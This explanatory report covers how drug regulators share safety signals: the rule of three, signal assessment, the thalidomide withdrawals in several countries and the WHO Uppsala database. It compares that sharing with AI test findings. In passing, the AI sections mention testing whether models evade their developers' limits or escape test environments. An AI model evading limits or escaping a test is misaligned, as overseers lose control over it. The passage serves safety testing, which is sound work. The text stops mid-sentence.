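# How national regulators share drug-safety signals, and what that offers for AI test findings

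## What a drug-safety signal is, and how an AI test finding differs

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they go on sale. National regulators do most of this work. Each one licenses medicines for its own territory, collects reports of patients who fell ill, and decides whether to change a label or stop sales. But the same medicine may be sold in dozens of countries, so a harm that doctors notice in one country matters to patients in the others. Since the 1960s, regulators have developed several ways to pass on warnings: a shared database under the World Health Organization (WHO), reporting duties on companies, and confidential exchanges between agencies.

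Governments now have a similar problem with AI. Public bodies in several countries test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sometimes find that a model can do something dangerous. People in many other countries may already be using that model, or will be within weeks. Whether the arrangements for medicines can help depends on how they work and how closely an AI test result resembles a drug-safety signal.

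### Why trials miss rare harms

A company needs a marketing authorisation, the legal permission to sell a medicine in a territory, before it can sell a new medicine there. A regulator can later restrict, suspend or withdraw that authorisation. Governments did not always require evidence of safety before sale. In 1937 an American firm sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity. At least 107 people died, according to Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno (2022) in *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could pursue the firm only for mislabelling. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring proof of safety.

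That proof now comes from clinical trials, and trials are too small to find rare harms. If a medicine causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial has liver failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which states that if something has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered it as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. A trial of 3,000 patients without one liver failure is therefore still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the medicine, up to about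 2,000 of them could have liver failure.

The same sum can also be used to plan a trial. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction, a company must study 3,000 people, according to *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017). The paper adds that this applies only to harms that do not normally occur without the medicine. Some people in any large trial will have a heart attack whether or not they take the drug, so a single case is almost no evidence that the drug caused it. Investigators then need enough patients to show a difference between those who took the drug and those who did not.

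Few companies test a new medicine in 3,000 people before approval. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers all 498 new medicines that the European Union approved centrally between 2011 and 2023, and counts everyone who received at least one dose, including healthy volunteers. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, if a harm never appears in groups of that size, we can rule it out only if it would be more common than about 1 in 600 for ordinary medicines or 1 in 110 for orphan medicines. About half of the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people. The median for vaccines was much higher, at 9,772.

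A separate weakness is that few trial participants take a medicine for long. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), its guidance for companies, the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take a medicine meant for long-term use before approval, but only 100 of them need to take it for a year. By the rule, a harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3 in every 100 long-term users without appearing among those 100. In the same guidance, the FDA says it expects some risks to become apparent only when tens of thousands or millions of people use the product. Of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32 per cent later had a safety event (a withdrawal, a new warning of the most prominent kind, or a public safety notice), according to *FDA's Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance System*, a set of agency training slides by Swank.

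### From one patient to a public warning

In the United States, the FDA does nearly all the work after a medicine is approved, from collecting reports to ordering changes. The European Union splits this work between the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national authorities of the member states. Some medicines there hold a single EU-wide authorisation from the European Commission, while others hold national ones. In Japan, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) does the scientific work and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare takes the formal decisions. WHO runs the programme through which countries pool their reports in a database in Uppsala, Sweden. It also advises governments, which matters most to those with small agencies. It does not authorise medicines and cannot remove them from any market.

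A suspected reaction passes through five steps on its way to the public: case report, signal, assessment, decision and warning.

A case report (formally, an individual case safety report) is a record of one patient's suspected reaction to a drug. A doctor, a pharmacist or the patient makes the report, and in the United States it usually goes to the manufacturer first. According to Swank, about 95 per cent of reports reach the FDA this way. American rules require the company to promptly report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected, including reactions abroad, so warnings can cross borders through companies. This also makes the regulator dependent on the companies. In December 1940, analysts at the American firm Winthrop confirmed that a batch of its antibacterial tablets contained a sedative. According to Coca and colleagues, the firm did not tell the FDA. The following March, an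 FDA official in Boston found three girls who had taken the drug and fallen into a coma.

Reports vary greatly in how useful they are. Swank contrasts two accounts of the same imaginary event. One records only that a man took Drug X for a skin infection and at some point his kidneys failed. In the other, a 60-year-old man's blood tests show normal kidneys on the day he starts the drug, and he arrives in hospital with kidney failure four days later. Doctors stop the drug, and five days after that his results are back to normal. The second account has enough detail for an assessor to use. Neither shows how often the reaction happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and press coverage or a lawsuit can increase the number of reports without any change in the drug. Regulators therefore advise against estimating a frequency from such reports and use the rule of three instead.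 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a harm that never appeared in a small trial look more common than it is.

The FDA's database received more than 2.18 million reports on medicines in 2019. In March 2026 the FDA began moving its reports on all products into one public system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes them in real time instead of quarterly, as the old system did.

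A safety signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm, strong enough to investigate but not yet proof, since the patient's illness or another medicine may turn out to be the cause. Under the EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the link must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action", and the information can come from experiments as well as from patients. At the FDA, a staff of mostly pharmacists and physicians reads the new reports each week. In Europe, the EMA monitors the EU's database, EudraVigilance, for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, and the member states monitor it for the rest, often with one state acting for the others. Companies have to monitor it too. Statistics guide much of this work, but the EMA's *Signal management* also describes a list of serious conditions that are often caused by medicines,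 and assessors give reports of these special attention regardless of the statistics.

Assessors then judge whether the medicine caused the reaction. They check whether the reaction followed the dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped, whether a higher dose makes it worse, and whether something else could explain it. One of Swank's examples is ticagrelor, a drug that keeps blood platelets from forming clots. Doctors had published a case of a patient on it who developed heart block, in which the heart's electrical signal fails between the upper and lower chambers. FDA staff searched for others, and accepted only patients whose heart block began within a month of starting the drug and who either recovered after stopping or stayed on it with a pacemaker. They found 26 in the database and one in the medical literature, 15 of them with a block less than 24 hours after the first dose. These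 27 well-described cases were enough for a new warning on the label. In the EU, the EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) assesses signals. If it needs more data, it usually gives the company two months to supply them and takes another 60 days to assess them, so a signal can take four months to settle, though PRAC can shorten the timetable.

According to the FDA's *Tracking and Acting on Safety Data Throughout a Drug's Lifecycle*, the agency generally requires the company to add a confirmed risk to the label and only rarely takes the drug off the market. PRAC can ask companies for data directly, but it does not make the final decision on regulatory action. A second EMA committee must endorse PRAC's recommendation before the company carries it out if the medicine has an EU-wide authorisation, while recommendations on nationally authorised medicines go to a group that represents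 the member states. PRAC can also recommend a referral, which moves a disputed medicine from the national authorities to a European assessment and a common decision. In Japan, the PMDA sends its analysis to the ministry, which instructs the company.

The last step is a public warning, such as a notice on the regulator's website, a letter to doctors or new wording in the drug's leaflet. Since 2015 the EMA has published that wording in every official EU language, so that patients in all member states can read the same text at about the same time. Regulators don't always keep to this order, because they also publish suspicions. Every quarter the FDA lists the signals it is still evaluating, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the FDA has found that the drug carries the risk. A doctor or a regulator abroad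 can therefore learn of a suspicion well before anyone has reached a decision, and has to judge alone what to make of it.

### AI test findings and AI incidents

An AI test finding is a result from deliberate testing that shows a dangerous capability or behaviour in an AI model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A tester might find that a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. The nearest official terms come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could have led to harm an "AI hazard". Most test findings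 would count as hazards, but the category also includes events outside testing, such as a hospital almost acting on a chatbot's wrong dose. A test can itself become an incident if the model gets out of the test environment and damages somebody's real systems.

Drug-safety signals and AI test findings leave different questions open. When a drug regulator receives a signal, a patient is already ill, and the regulator needs to find out whether the medicine was the cause. When a tester reports a finding, the model's behaviour is already on record, and anyone with access to the same model can try to reproduce it. The tester still doesn't know whether the behaviour would cause harm outside the test, with real users and real defences. Case reports from more countries help answer the drug question, but similar reports help much less with the AI question, and a second institute would rather have the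 model and the test itself. Sharing those carries a risk that sharing case reports, which are useful mainly to doctors, does not, because a precise account of how to draw a harmful capability out of a model also helps people who want to misuse it.

The rule of three also applies to an AI test that finds no failures. If a model behaves safely in 3,000 independent runs, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be 1 in 1,000. A clean result is less reassuring for a model than for a drug, because some users deliberately try to get the dangerous behaviour, whereas patients do not try to get liver failure. Harmless results under one set of prompts put no limit on what a determined person will obtain with another.

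AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Developers give them access to a model, often before its release and largely by voluntary agreement. Their staff test, for example, whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or whether it evades the limits its developer set. They report the results to the developer and to their own government. Most of the institutes cannot order a model off the market. Britain and the United States also have nothing like a marketing authorisation for AI models. A developer there needs no general permission to release one, so there is no permission for a regulator to suspend. The FDA's label changes, and companies' willingness to make them, depend on a power over market access that most AI institutes lack.

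### Three questions for every case

When a regulator in one country finds a danger in a product used in other countries, we can ask three questions to judge how well the arrangement for sharing that finding worked.

1. How did the warning cross the border? It may have gone by letter, through a company's report, through a database, in a confidential call or in a newspaper. The route affects how soon it arrived and how much of the evidence came with it, and where there was no regular route, as with thalidomide in 1961, countries acted on very different dates.

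2. Who was obliged to answer it? Receiving a warning is a weaker thing than having to respond. Under the rules that the EMA sets out, PRAC adopts a recommendation every time it discusses a signal, and a company that receives a request for data gets a deadline with it. A regulator outside the EU can read the same recommendation on the same day and owe nobody a reply.

3. What happened when countries disagreed? Two competent regulators can read the same data and decide differently, sometimes for good reasons: one country may have a safer alternative on the shelf, or more of the disease. Within the EU a referral can force a common answer. Elsewhere each country keeps its own, and patients on either side of a border may get opposite advice about the same pill.

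## Thalidomide, 1961 to 1962: one warning, different national dates

The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal first put its sedative thalidomide into a flu remedy in November 1956. A year later it launched the drug on its own as Contergan, a sleeping pill that it advertised as completely harmless. Doctors soon also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Grünenthal and its licensees sold it in 46 countries, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) puts the West German number at some 5,000, about half the total.

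Thalidomide damages an embryo only if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, when many women do not yet know that they are pregnant. A trial of any size misses this harm unless it includes women at that stage and someone later examines their babies. The rule of three does not help, because it puts an upper limit on the rate of harm only for people like those in the trial. *The History of Thalidomide*, a book chapter on how scientists tested the drug, reports that Grünenthal had not given it to pregnant animals before selling it.

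### Nerve damage came to light first

In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether thalidomide could be toxic to nerves, after finding nerve inflammation in three patients who had taken it for a year. The firm replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although pharmacists and doctors had been telling its representatives about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Voss presented his cases at a congress in April 1960, and other doctors then reported their own. One of them, Frenkel, submitted a paper on 20 patients. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the journal did not print it until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear.

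In its 31 December 1960 issue, the *British Medical Journal* had already printed a letter from A. Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, about four patients whose feet and hands tingled after 18 months or more on thalidomide. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 such cases, and Grünenthal had to take steps to make the drug available only on prescription.

### How the birth defects became a warning

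William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, was the first to suspect thalidomide of harming babies. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a child with malformed arms and a blocked bowel, then a second child with similar limbs 20 days later, and a third on 8 June. The only drug in the mothers' notes was Distaval, the British and Australian brand name for thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded his hospital to stop using it. He twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the expense. McBride also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, the British company that sold the drug in most of the Commonwealth. They assured him they would pass his concern to London, but the London office did not receive it until 21 November, more than five months after the hospital had stopped using the drug.

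In West Germany, meanwhile, doctors had noticed an epidemic of birth defects but did not know its cause. By August 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, estimated that gross limb defects had become ten times as common in his city, and perhaps a hundred times as common in some towns further west. Another paediatrician, Weicker, had detailed histories of 20 affected children that month, and thalidomide (sold as Contergan) appeared in five of them. He stopped suspecting the drug because somebody had told him, wrongly, that Americans used it widely and had no such births.

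Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that on 11 November Lenz visited the parents of a girl born without arms, and the mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan. The next day he visited another family and established that that mother had taken it too. He told Weicker, who went back through his larger collection of histories and found 34 mothers who had definitely used the drug.

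Lenz reported his suspicion to Grünenthal on 15 November, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The firm told him its representatives would visit within a few days. He thought this too slow and sent a registered express letter on the 16th.

### Two companies act within three weeks

Grünenthal stopped distributing the drug in West Germany on 26 November, ten days after the letter, according to Medical News Today's *How the thalidomide scandal led to safer drugs*. The German weekly Jungle World notes that a newspaper exposé appeared just before the drug disappeared from West German pharmacies, and the exposé probably hurried the firm. The company made the decision itself. West Germany had no effective drug law or regulatory oversight, according to Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, so Lenz had taken his evidence to the company, which had the most to lose but was the only body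 that could act quickly.

Distillers now had reports from both McBride and Lenz. It ended British sales on 2 December, according to Medical News Today, though Vargesson dates the withdrawal to November. Here too the manufacturer made the decision. According to BTW Media, Britain had no modern licensing system and relied mostly on companies to police themselves.

*The Lancet* published McBride's letter on 16 December, two weeks after the British withdrawal. He wrote that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5 per cent of all babies have some congenital abnormality. The letter was the first account in a medical journal of the drug's danger to unborn children, so doctors and officials elsewhere who relied on journals learned of the evidence later than the companies did.

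### Canada waits three months

The American company Merrell sent its data on thalidomide to Canada's Department of National Health and Welfare on 8 September 1960. The department approved the drug on 22 November, after reviewing a 500-page submission in under 11 weeks, according to an article in The Conversation that draws on Merrell's chronology. The drug reached pharmacies on 1 April 1961. A Montreal firm, Frank W. Horner, introduced a second brand that autumn.

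Merrell claims that it learned of the birth defects on 29 November 1961. According to a newspaper report from the following summer, Canadian health officials learned of them two days later. So the warning reached a government department in Ottawa less than a week after Grünenthal withdrew the drug. The department did not ask Merrell to withdraw it until three months later, and sales officially ended on 2 March 1962. Some pharmacies still had the drug in mid-May, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*.

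The health minister, J. Waldo Monteith, denied in July 1962 that the government had delayed. He said the reports of safety problems had been "sketchy". The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada rejects this. In *The Canadian Tragedy*, the association calls it "unbelievable" that the drug remained legal in Canada for three full months after it was withdrawn in the country that invented it, and asks how many victims an earlier decision could have spared.

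Monteith had some grounds for calling the evidence thin. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, then probably the leading expert on substances that cause birth defects, doubted that thalidomide was to blame. Some mothers who had taken it had healthy children, and some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. Researchers later found that the first group had taken the drug outside the days of pregnancy when it causes birth defects, and that some of the second had taken it in mixed remedies that were not identified as containing it.

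But officials could have suspended a sleeping pill while they checked, without meeting Warkany's standard of proof. They could have asked Lenz for his cases, and The Conversation asks how long it would have taken them to contact McBride. It also asks whether two European governments would have acted on sketchy information, but that comparison is unfair to Monteith because the companies, not the governments, made those decisions. C. A. Morrell, the head of Canada's Food and Drugs Directorate, seems to have remained unconvinced even after the withdrawal. When a doctor complained about it, Morrell encouraged him to have his colleagues press for the drug's return.

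### Japan waits until its own cases appear

Japan had approved thalidomide after less than two hours of review. In *サリドマイド薬害について* (2010), a statement to the health ministry, the victims' foundation Ishizue (いしずえ) explains that an internal ministry rule let officials approve well-known medicines with little scrutiny if they were already on sale in advanced countries. It adds that West Germany was still preparing its own launch at the time.

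The fullest account of what followed is the journalist Shuji Kawamata's *サリドマイド事件の歴史的資料* (2022), an essay on the historical records of the case. News of Lenz's warning reached the manufacturer, Dainippon, on 4 December 1961. Dainippon consulted the ministry two days later, and sales continued on the ground that the warning had no scientific basis. The *Asahi* newspaper's Bonn correspondent also filed a story about thalidomide that month, but his editors did not run it.

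The Japanese public first read about the harm on 17 May 1962. Manufacturers then stopped shipments, but pharmacies kept selling their stock. On 28 August a doctor reported Japanese cases at a scientific meeting, newspapers covered the report, and on 13 September the companies announced an end to sales. *サリドマイド被害説明用冊子*, a patient booklet from Japan's medicines agency (PMDA), likewise attributes public awareness of the danger to reports from doctors in Japan. Some pharmacies were still selling the drug in August 1963. Japan's National Institute of Public Health (NIPH) says the recall probably ended at the end of that year.

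The ministry's objection became harder to defend over the following months. On 28 April 1962 George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, published a letter showing that pregnant rabbits given thalidomide had young with shortened front legs. Later that year *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that the new type of malformation affected 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not increased. The Japanese state still contested the causal link in court until it settled with the families in 1974. Kawamata knows of no other developed country whose government contested the link in court.

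### Countries further down the chain

Thalidomide went on sale in Brazil in 1958, and its marketing there ended in 1962 because of the birth defects (Machado de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020, *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*). In Spain, Grünenthal allowed its sister company in Madrid not to warn doctors about the defects, if the Wikipedia article *Thalidomide scandal* is right. Taiwan imported the drug from Japan, and doctors confirmed 38 affected children there, according to a survivor's talk published by the Japanese drug-safety group NPOJIP. A country that imports a drug through another country may depend on that country's regulator as well as on the regulator where the danger first appeared.

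| Country | How the warning arrived | Who could stop sales | Sales stopped | Days after West Germany | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Lenz told Grünenthal on 15 and 16 November 1961 | Grünenthal; no effective regulator | 26 November 1961 | 0 | Medical News Today |
| United Kingdom | Distillers' Australian staff passed on McBride's report on 21 November 1961; Lenz's findings came from Germany | Distillers; no modern licensing system | 2 December 1961 | 6 | Medical News Today |
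| Canada | Merrell knew by 29 November 1961, health officials two days later | Merrell, Horner and the federal health department | 2 March 1962 | 96 | TVAC |
| Japan | Dainippon knew on 4 December 1961 and consulted the ministry on 6 December | Dainippon, other manufacturers and the health ministry | 13 September 1962 | 291 | Kawamata |
| Brazil | Not established | Not established | 1962, month not established | Not established | Machado de Jesus and colleagues |

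### How many births came from the delays

Nobody has a sound figure for how many children the delays harmed. Kawamata writes that the slow and incomplete withdrawal doubled the harm in Japan, but gives no calculation. For Canada, The Conversation reports more than 100 affected children and a recent book's estimate of over 400, many of whom died early. Neither total shows how many were harmed during the three-month delay.

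Someone could make an estimate from the timing of the damage. A full-term birth comes about 266 days after fertilisation, and the drug does its damage if the mother takes it between day 20 and day 36, which is 230 to 246 days before the birth. Had Japan stopped all use on 6 December 1961, the day Dainippon consulted the ministry, the first children spared would have been those due in late July 1962. The last children harmed by tablets taken before the September announcement would have been due in mid-May 1963. For Canada, the same calculation gives births from mid-July to early November 1962.

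Counting the affected children born in those months would give a rough answer. The count would include some children whose mothers would have taken tablets they already had at home even without the delay, and it would leave out children who were stillborn or died before anyone recorded the cause. Kawamata reports an estimate of about 1,000 victims in Japan, two thirds of whom died before or soon after birth.

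NIPH's yearly figures show 253 confirmed patients born between 1959 and 1964, with the peak in 1962. (Japan has since certified 309 victims, and the government accepts responsibility for their injuries, according to a ministry official's foreword to Hinoshita (2020), in *Guide for the Management of Thalidomide Embryopathy*.) Children born in the first half of 1962 were exposed before the warning reached Japan, so only counts by month could separate them from children exposed afterward.

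### Why the United States never approved it

Merrell also applied to the FDA in 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist. Under the 1938 law, the FDA could refuse a new drug on safety grounds, but a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object in time.

Kelsey did not trust the safety data that Merrell had sent, and reports she then read of nerve damage in long-term users added to her doubts. Because Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide for morning sickness, among other uses, she also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. TVAC notes that the company never supplied any. Global Health NOW recounts that she kept the application waiting, despite pressure to approve it, until news of the birth defects arrived, and that Merrell then withdrew it. She had insisted that Merrell answer a question about safety before it could sell the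 drug, though she had not predicted the deformities.

According to TVAC, Canada approved the drug on the same information that the FDA found insufficient. But Canada approved it five weeks before Florence's letter on nerve damage appeared in Britain. The drug did not reach Canadian pharmacies until three months after the letter, so the department still had time to reconsider.

Kelsey's refusal did not keep the drug entirely out of the country. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. The law did not require doctors to record which patients got the tablets. Americans also could not count on caution like Kelsey's. Helen Taussig, a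 paediatric cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University who described the disaster in *Scientific American* in 1962, was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug.

### Would better sharing have prevented the harm?

The best evidence that a better system for sharing warnings would have helped comes from the five months between June and November 1961. If McBride's suspicion had gone straight to Lenz, the Germans might have found the cause in early summer, and Grünenthal might have stopped sales before thousands more women took the drug. Weicker would also have learned from a short enquiry to Washington that thalidomide was not on sale in the United States, which would have removed his reason for dismissing it as the cause.

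Even so, an early message might have changed little. McBride's three cases did not convince the professor in his own city, and they might not have convinced Grünenthal, which had dismissed Voss's three patients. Faster exchange between countries could not have spread a warning about birth defects in 1959 and 1960, because nobody had yet linked them to the drug. *A history of thalidomide in India* (Wimmelbücker and Kar, 2023) explains that doctors then mostly kept no record of who took the drug, and that countries set up systems to monitor birth defects only after the disaster.

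Canada and Japan are the clearest evidence against the claim. Officials in both countries knew of the danger within two weeks of the German withdrawal, and with a faster channel they would have known a few days sooner at most. The drug still stayed on sale for months. No rule required officials to decide by a certain date or to explain why they had not.

India and the neighbouring Portuguese colony of Goa offer another test, because their drug laws differed. India required companies to register imported drugs. In January 1961 Distillers was still waiting for approval to sell thalidomide there, and Wimmelbücker and Kar find no evidence that it ever sold any. Goa required no registration, and Grünenthal's distributor had the drug by November 1959. Registration was only part of the reason for the difference, since both companies mainly made antibiotics, which Indian firms already produced, and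 import restrictions slowed them down. Still, the delay kept the drug out of India, and it did not depend on officials in Delhi knowing that the drug was dangerous.

Sharing did contribute to the American outcome, since foreign reports of nerve damage strengthened Kelsey's existing doubts about the company's data. Those reports were effective because she could keep the drug off the market while she waited for an answer. In Canada and Japan the drug was already on sale, so waiting for better evidence meant that women went on taking it.

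### The laws that followed

In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver, whose drug-safety bill was by his own account losing momentum, alerted the press to thalidomide. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October, and they took effect in February 1963. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA had actually approved it. They also had to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people, report their findings during the trial, and have investigators keep records of who received the drug. These testing rules closed the gap that had let Merrell hand out its tablets.

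The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the new law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Critics argued that the law held back useful medicines and raised prices. The drop alone does not show how many of the missing drugs would have been worth having.

Canada amended its Food and Drugs Act in December 1962, restricting the distribution of samples and banning the sale of thalidomide. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963. The committee had no legal powers at first, but companies agreed not to test or sell a new drug without its clearance. Parliament replaced this arrangement with compulsory licensing in the Medicines Act 1968.

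The European Community, which then had six members and did not include Britain, adopted Council Directive 65/65/EEC in January 1965. It required each member state to ban the sale of any branded medicine that its own national authority had not authorised. The authority had to refuse a medicine that was harmful in normal use or lacked evidence that it worked, and had to suspend or revoke the authorisation if such a problem came to light later. Each state still made its own decision, which could differ from its neighbour's. Countries began to pool case reports routinely only with a pilot project that WHO started in 1968.

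## The WHO database in Uppsala: pooling reports from many countries

In 1963 WHO's member states, voting in the World Health Assembly, adopted a resolution (WHA16.36) that reaffirmed the need to spread information about adverse drug reactions quickly. In 1968 WHO began a pilot project with ten countries that already had national reporting systems, according to *WHODrug*, an article on the programme's drug dictionary. The review article *Pharmacovigilance* describes the aim as a system that could detect "previously unknown or poorly understood adverse effects" and that any country could use. The Assembly passed another resolution on international monitoring in 1970. In 1978 WHO and the Swedish government founded the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit foundation that has run the shared database, VigiBase, ever since.

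Pooling helps most with rare reactions. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in 1 of every 50,000 users, and doctors report one case in ten. A country with 100,000 users would have, on average, two cases but only 0.2 reports, so its regulator would most likely receive none. Fifty such countries together would average ten reports, which is enough to prompt someone to review them.

### Members, and the American withdrawal

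Uppsala Monitoring Centre counts over 180 member countries and regions, though some are associate members that do not yet contribute regularly. The database contains reports from over 160 countries, according to *VigiBase* (2026), a profile of the database. It held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). In mid-2022 it held 31.3 million. About 70 per cent of all reports arrived in the last ten years, and nearly 14 per cent of the total concern COVID-19 vaccines.

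Those counts predate the American departure from WHO, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, from the US health department (HHS), says the government has ended its funding, recalled its staff, and stopped official participation in WHO's committees, governance and technical working groups. Sending case reports to a foundation in Sweden is a different activity, and it is unclear whether the FDA has stopped. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) says the department will work directly with other countries, which would leave room for a separate arrangement with Uppsala.

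A lot of data depends on the answer. After removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 11.1 million (about 28 per cent) of VigiBase's remaining 39.5 million reports were also in the FDA's database for medicines. Another 1.3 million were also in the American vaccine database. Some of these reports describe patients outside the United States, because the FDA also collects foreign cases from companies. If the transfers ended, the Uppsala centre would still have the old reports and could probably recover some of the new ones from the files the FDA publishes. American assessors could lose access to other countries' reports.

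### From a clinic in Accra to Uppsala

If a doctor in Accra treats a woman for liver failure three weeks after she started a new medicine, the doctor can report the case to Ghana's national centre, which also takes reports from patients, pharmacists and companies. Staff there review the report and send it to the WHO database in Uppsala.

Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* asks member countries to send reports at least every quarter, and preferably more often. A report can therefore be three months old before an assessor in another country can find it. Since 2017, the EMA has regularly sent Uppsala the European reports in its own database on behalf of European Union countries, as EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* explains.

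The report travels as an electronic file in a format called E2B, which comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. E2B divides a report into numbered fields. In the current version, D.5 holds the patient's sex, E.i.4 holds the date the reaction began, and G.k.1 records whether the reporter suspects a drug, thinks it interacted with another, or only notes that the patient was taking it. Because every country uses the same fields, a computer in Uppsala can read the Ghanaian file without anyone retyping it.

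The fields mostly hold codes from two shared vocabularies. MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, supplies the codes for reactions. WHODrug supplies those for medicines and links brand names to active ingredients. In 1961 an official comparing German reports on Contergan with British reports on Distaval had to know that both were thalidomide. With WHODrug, a single search finds both brands and any mixed remedy that contains the drug, as long as the report gives the product's name. Coding reactions takes more judgement. MedDRA has separate terms for hepatic failure, acute hepatic failure and fulminant hepatitis, so three coders could code three similar cases under different terms, and a count of any one term would miss two of them.

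Many reports are also incomplete. Uppsala scores each one for completeness from 0 to 1, taking off a share for every missing item. A report that gives neither the time from first dose to reaction nor the outcome, but is otherwise complete, scores 0.35. Panajotovikj and Mestres report that 0.35 is also the median score for reports submitted since 2015. The most complete quarter of reports has improved recently, scoring above 0.62 in 2025, but most reports still resemble the first of Swank's two kidney-failure accounts more than the second.

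### The company's fifteen days

The Ghanaian doctor might also mention the case to the manufacturer's local representative. That starts a second process, which does not go through Uppsala.

Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 calendar days, whether they occur in the United States or abroad. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" means that the approved product information does not already describe the reaction. Canada and Japan also set a 15-day deadline for serious and unexpected foreign reactions. In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to report every serious suspected reaction, expected or not, to the EMA's database within 15 days, wherever it occurs. Companies must also tell European authorities immediately if any other country bans or restricts the medicine.

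The 15 days start once the company has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. McBride gave Distillers' Australian representatives all four in 1961. Under today's rules, the 15 days would have started when they heard his report, months before it reached London.

So the company route is faster than a quarterly transfer, it is compulsory, and the report must go to a named regulator. But it reaches only the countries where the company sells the medicine, and it depends on the company recognising a reportable reaction. In June 2012 the EMA announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports that Roche, a Swiss drug maker, had never evaluated to see whether it should pass them on. They came from an American patient-support programme and included 15,161 deaths. Many of those patients may have died of their illness, but no regulator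 had been able to check.

Because there are two routes, the same patient can also appear several times. The doctor tells the national centre, the company tells regulators in Europe and America, and each of them may forward its own copy to Uppsala. The VigiBase extract in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* held about 36 million reports. That makes about 650 trillion possible pairs, too many to check without software. Uppsala's program, vigiMatch, scores pairs of reports with a statistical model. Two reports that share a rare reaction and an unusual drug get a higher score than two that share a headache and paracetamol.

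Panajotovikj and Mestres used a simpler test, treating two reports as copies if all the compared fields matched, or if they differed only by one missing entry or one character in a single field. This removed about 7 per cent of the reports in VigiBase and 23 per cent of those in the FDA's database. Any such rule removes some reports of different patients who look alike on paper and misses some duplicates that describe the same patient differently.

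### Counting more than expected

With tens of millions of reports, assessors need some way to choose which ones to read. The usual method is disproportionality analysis, which asks whether a drug and a reaction appear together in reports more often than they would if the two were unrelated. Uppsala's measure is the Information Component, or IC:

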